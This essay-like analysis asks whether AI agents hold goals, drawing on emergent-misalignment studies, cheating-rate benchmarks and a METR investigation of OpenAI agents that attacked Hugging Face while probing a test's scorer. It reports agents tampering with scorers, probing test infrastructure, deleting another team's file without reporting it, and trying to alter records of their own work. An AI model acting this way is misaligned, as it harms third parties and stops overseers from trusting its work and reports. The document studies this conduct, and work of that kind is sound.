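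The critic's claim about where agency comes from has held up less well. Developers now use much more reinforcement learning, so today's agents may not be as tool-like as GPT-4. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, mentions an unreleased model that OpenAI calls its "highly-persistent internal model". The name suggests that persistence depends on the model as well as on the program around it.

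Ordinary use can't settle whether the stronger claim is true, because an aim that rarely affects payroll programs or games would not show up in either. One commenter on Soares's essay distinguished being able to pursue goals from having a goal, since a person can pursue almost anything for a while without devoting their life to one objective. Another compared many human desires to a business that makes apple pies while they are profitable and closes when they aren't, without fighting to survive. Someone objected that the owner probably wanted money throughout. An AI agent might likewise drop one assignment for the next while keeping another aim, such as passing whatever checks it faces.

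### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment, the spread of bad behaviour from one narrow training task to unrelated situations, provides a more direct test. Betley and colleagues reported it in 2025. According to the summary in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), they further trained well-behaved language models on answers containing insecure code. The models learned to write such code, but they also began to give toxic and otherwise harmful answers to general questions. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

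Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code presented as educational. Learning to write insecure code therefore can't be enough to cause the wider change, which seems to depend on giving someone bad code without a good reason.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) repeated the experiment on GPT-4o with six tests, and misalignment rose on all of them. The increase was 23.1 percentage points on a test of deception, 19.5 on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, and 13.4 on the researchers' own alignment test. The researchers suggest that the model may treat handing over insecure code without a warning as a kind of deception.

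*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) compared GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two large Qwen models. Each answered Betley and colleagues' eight open-ended questions 30 times, and GPT-4o scored the answers. Alignment fell in all four models after training on insecure code. But *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* cites one study that found no such effect in Qwen3-32B after the same kind of training, and another that found little or none in two Qwen models trained to game their rewards.

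#### Narrow and broad influences

These results are evidence against the idea that training strengthens only influences closely tied to the training situation. But shard theory doesn't require influences to be that narrow. The diamond shard in Turner's story, for example, becomes active in more and more situations. A calculation with Lang's addition formula shows how a narrow task could strengthen a broad influence.

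Suppose two influences affect whether a model gives a harmful answer. One is active only when the model writes code, and the other is active everywhere. At first, the network's total score for a harmful answer is 4 lower than for a harmless one, both in code and in conversation.

1. The probability of a harmful answer is 1/(1 + e⁴), or about 2 per cent, in both settings.
2. Training on insecure code raises the total for code to +2, which makes the probability there about 88 per cent.
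3. Both influences were equally active during this training, so each grows by 3.
4. In conversation only the broad influence is active. The total there rises to −1, and the probability of a harmful answer rises to about 27 per cent.

The model changes most in the setting where it trained, but it also changes elsewhere, although none of the new examples came from conversation.

OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes a broad influence of this kind. It attributes the effect to features inside the network that correspond to personas, or types of character. The researchers found that training on a small number of correct answers was enough to suppress the misalignment, even when those answers were about a different subject from the original bad ones. If the original training had created many separate bad habits, correct answers about one subject should have left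 most of them in place. The researchers warn that other kinds of misalignment may be harder to remove.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, compared models' activations before and after narrow training. The changes on the training prompts overlapped moderately to highly with the changes on unrelated test prompts, as one would expect if the same influence affected both. The researchers also varied the learning schedule for one narrow task, but did not find a schedule under which the model fit the training data equally well and behaved better outside that task.

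Context still matters, because the misalignment varies across questions. Zhang and colleagues could predict some of this variation from the activations that the test questions produced before the narrow training. So the most likely explanation is that the training strengthened a broad influence that already existed in some form, and that some questions activate it more than others. Shard theorists can accept this, provided they don't assume that an influence learned while writing code will affect only coding.

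Part of the effect may also come from further training disturbing a well-behaved model. OpenAI's researchers found that GPT-4o became mildly incoherent and misaligned after 5 to 10 steps of training on harmless data from humans. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, models that were better aligned at the start deteriorated more, with a correlation of −0.60, but this may only show that some models are more sensitive to further training. The secure-code comparison suggests that disturbance doesn't explain the whole effect.

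These results do not show that the models acquired a new goal in the behavioural sense. A model that gives villainous answers to eight questions has not brought about any outcome or overcome any obstacle. Someone taking the intentional stance might say that it wants to do harm, or that it is playing a character who does. Researchers could distinguish between these descriptions by giving the model a long task in which doing harm takes effort and observing whether it persists after its first attempt fails.

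### What a cheating rate shows

Cheating might also carry over from one assignment to another. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test, in which each model faces 25 scenarios in 11 environments and every variant is run five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. One agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using, and finished without reporting it.

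Gray Swan tested 20 models. Each model's score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the 25 scenarios. The results below include figures from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news article.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
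| Gemini 4 Neon (Google DeepMind) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google DeepMind) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google DeepMind) | 62.8% |

Two models can have the same average rate of cheating but very different patterns of behaviour. Suppose that, across 25 scenarios, one model cheats in every run of five scenarios and never in the other 20, while another cheats in a fifth of its runs in every scenario. Both average 20 per cent, but the first model's tendency to cheat depends on context, while the second's carries over to all the situations tested.

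A model that cheats in only a few scenarios cannot get a high score, because each of the 25 scenarios can add at most 4 percentage points to the average. Gemini 3.8 Flash must therefore have cheated in at least 16 scenarios, and Grok 4.7 in at least 13. But GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8 per cent could come from cheating in one run out of five in a single scenario.

How often an agent cheats doesn't show what goal the cheating serves. The agent that deleted the file may have been trying to free up space or finish quickly, or it may have failed to check who was using the file. Researchers could distinguish some of the possible goals by changing the task. If the shortcut were slower than the honest method, an agent that wants to finish quickly should stop taking it. If the agent were told that nobody would score the result, and it wanted a high score, it should lose interest in the shortcut.

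#### How instructions and examples change the rate

Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks with three prompts, and audited all 1,518 runs. The strictest prompt, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure, reduced the cheating rate from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating under this prompt, and four cheated more when told not to.

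The large drop suggests that much of the cheating depended on the instructions, since the same models mostly stopped when they were clearly told not to cheat. However, the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web for answers to probing the systems that ran the test. A system that wanted to pass would switch methods if one became harder, so the shift is some evidence of wanting in Soares's sense. The evidence is not strong, because the mix would also shift if the prompt discouraged web searches more than probing.

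What agents have recently seen can also affect whether they cheat on a new problem. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. When the instructions said that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 33 per cent of agents cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Of those who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated. Vaid then gave agents a new problem with no record of earlier work. Among those who had seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated, compared with 32 per cent of those who had seen an empty record.

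In Vaid's experiment, cheating carried over to a new task because of what the agents had seen. The experiment did not retrain them, so this differs from emergent misalignment. An observer who saw only the group in which 70 per cent cheated might conclude that these models have a settled desire to pass by any means, although two-thirds of agents with a different recent history did the new problem honestly.

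Measured rates of cheating also depend on how researchers look for it. For its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK's AI Security Institute used a language model to check agents' reasoning and actions, and it treats the results as lower bounds because the checker may miss some cases. Kouremetis found cheating in 37.1 per cent of passes under the ordinary prompt, whereas an earlier audit of a cybersecurity benchmark found it in 0.3 per cent of logs. These two figures are not directly comparable because the studies counted different things.

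#### From low stakes to high stakes

The headline of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, quotes the view that such cheating is a warning about settings where more is at stake. That inference depends on the same influence being active in both settings. InternetUA reports some support for the inference from research Anthropic published in August 2026, in which models that learned to cheat during training later behaved badly in more serious ways. But higher stakes might activate influences that restrain a model, much as Kouremetis's strict prompt did. Only tests that vary the stakes can show which effect is larger.

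A low rate of cheating also has limits as evidence. *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* records an exchange about an earlier Astra model. A critic's objection was "Low Rates of Cheating ≠ Alignment". An OpenAI employee who writes as roon agreed, but maintained that Astra was in some real sense more aligned than Sol, another OpenAI model. Both can be right, because a low rate is good evidence against a strong tendency to cheat in situations like those tested, but doesn't show what a model would pursue in other situations. A schemer could also get a low rate.

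### Attributing a motive to OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated with help from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and concluded that the agents' main motive was apparently to understand the program that scored the test, not to steal the answers.

The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises why agents took part, based on that reasoning. The most common reason was to learn how the scorer worked in order to trick or tamper with it. Some agents wanted solutions to particular tasks or access to shared resources. METR also mentions a general inclination to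 help other agents.

The agents' beliefs make this interpretation more plausible. Many were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution, so they had little reason to look for one. They also believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained an answer, which gave them a reason to find out how it worked. OpenAI had not included that check. The agents had inferred it from a published paper about the test, and a commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, a forum post about the findings, pointed out that the test's public code does contain one. The false belief therefore has an ordinary explanation, as Dennett requires. Together, the belief and the desire explain the agents' otherwise puzzling interest in the scorer.

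The agents kept trying to get round the scorer, so the attribution holds fairly well in the intentional-stance sense. It holds less clearly in the behavioural sense, because they did not reliably succeed. METR says they never found a general way to get round the scorer during the period it studied.

The investigation did not establish a goal in the mechanistic sense, because transcripts record what agents wrote and did, not the activations that produced it. The written reasoning may still have helped to cause the actions, as it did for GPT-OSS-20B in a much simpler task. METR could not query the main model involved because OpenAI had deactivated it and locked it away after the incident. Investigators therefore could not test that model's motive directly by telling new copies that the scorer checked only the final answer and observing whether they still tried to learn how the scorer worked.

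There was too much material for people to read, so AI agents did most of the reading, though METR itself calls them often unreliable. The results could also depend on the search criteria. A strict search found that at least 20 per cent of the agents studied were clearly interested in altering the records of their own work. Earlier searches, which used looser criteria and also counted some other kinds of tampering, put the figure at about 50 per cent. In a footnote quoted by one commenter, METR describes a case in which the model doing the analysis failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive. A second model, asked to review the case, suggested that the first might have overstated the problem.

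Even if METR is right about the agents' motive, that motive may not extend beyond this test. The agreed scope did not cover whether the incident belonged to a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, or how the behaviour arose in training. The test was also unusual. According to another commenter, METR estimated that about 30 to 40 per cent of its target programs were impossible to exploit in the required way, and nearly all the agents involved had started on this test. At least one agent recognised the activity as malicious and decided not to take part.

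An impossible task and a supposedly strict scorer might produce an interest in scoring that the model would not show elsewhere. Researchers could test this by giving it solvable tasks, tasks with no score, and impossible tasks that it is allowed to report as impossible. If it still tried to learn how its work would be judged, even when knowing this would not help it do the task, METR's explanation would apply beyond that one week in July.
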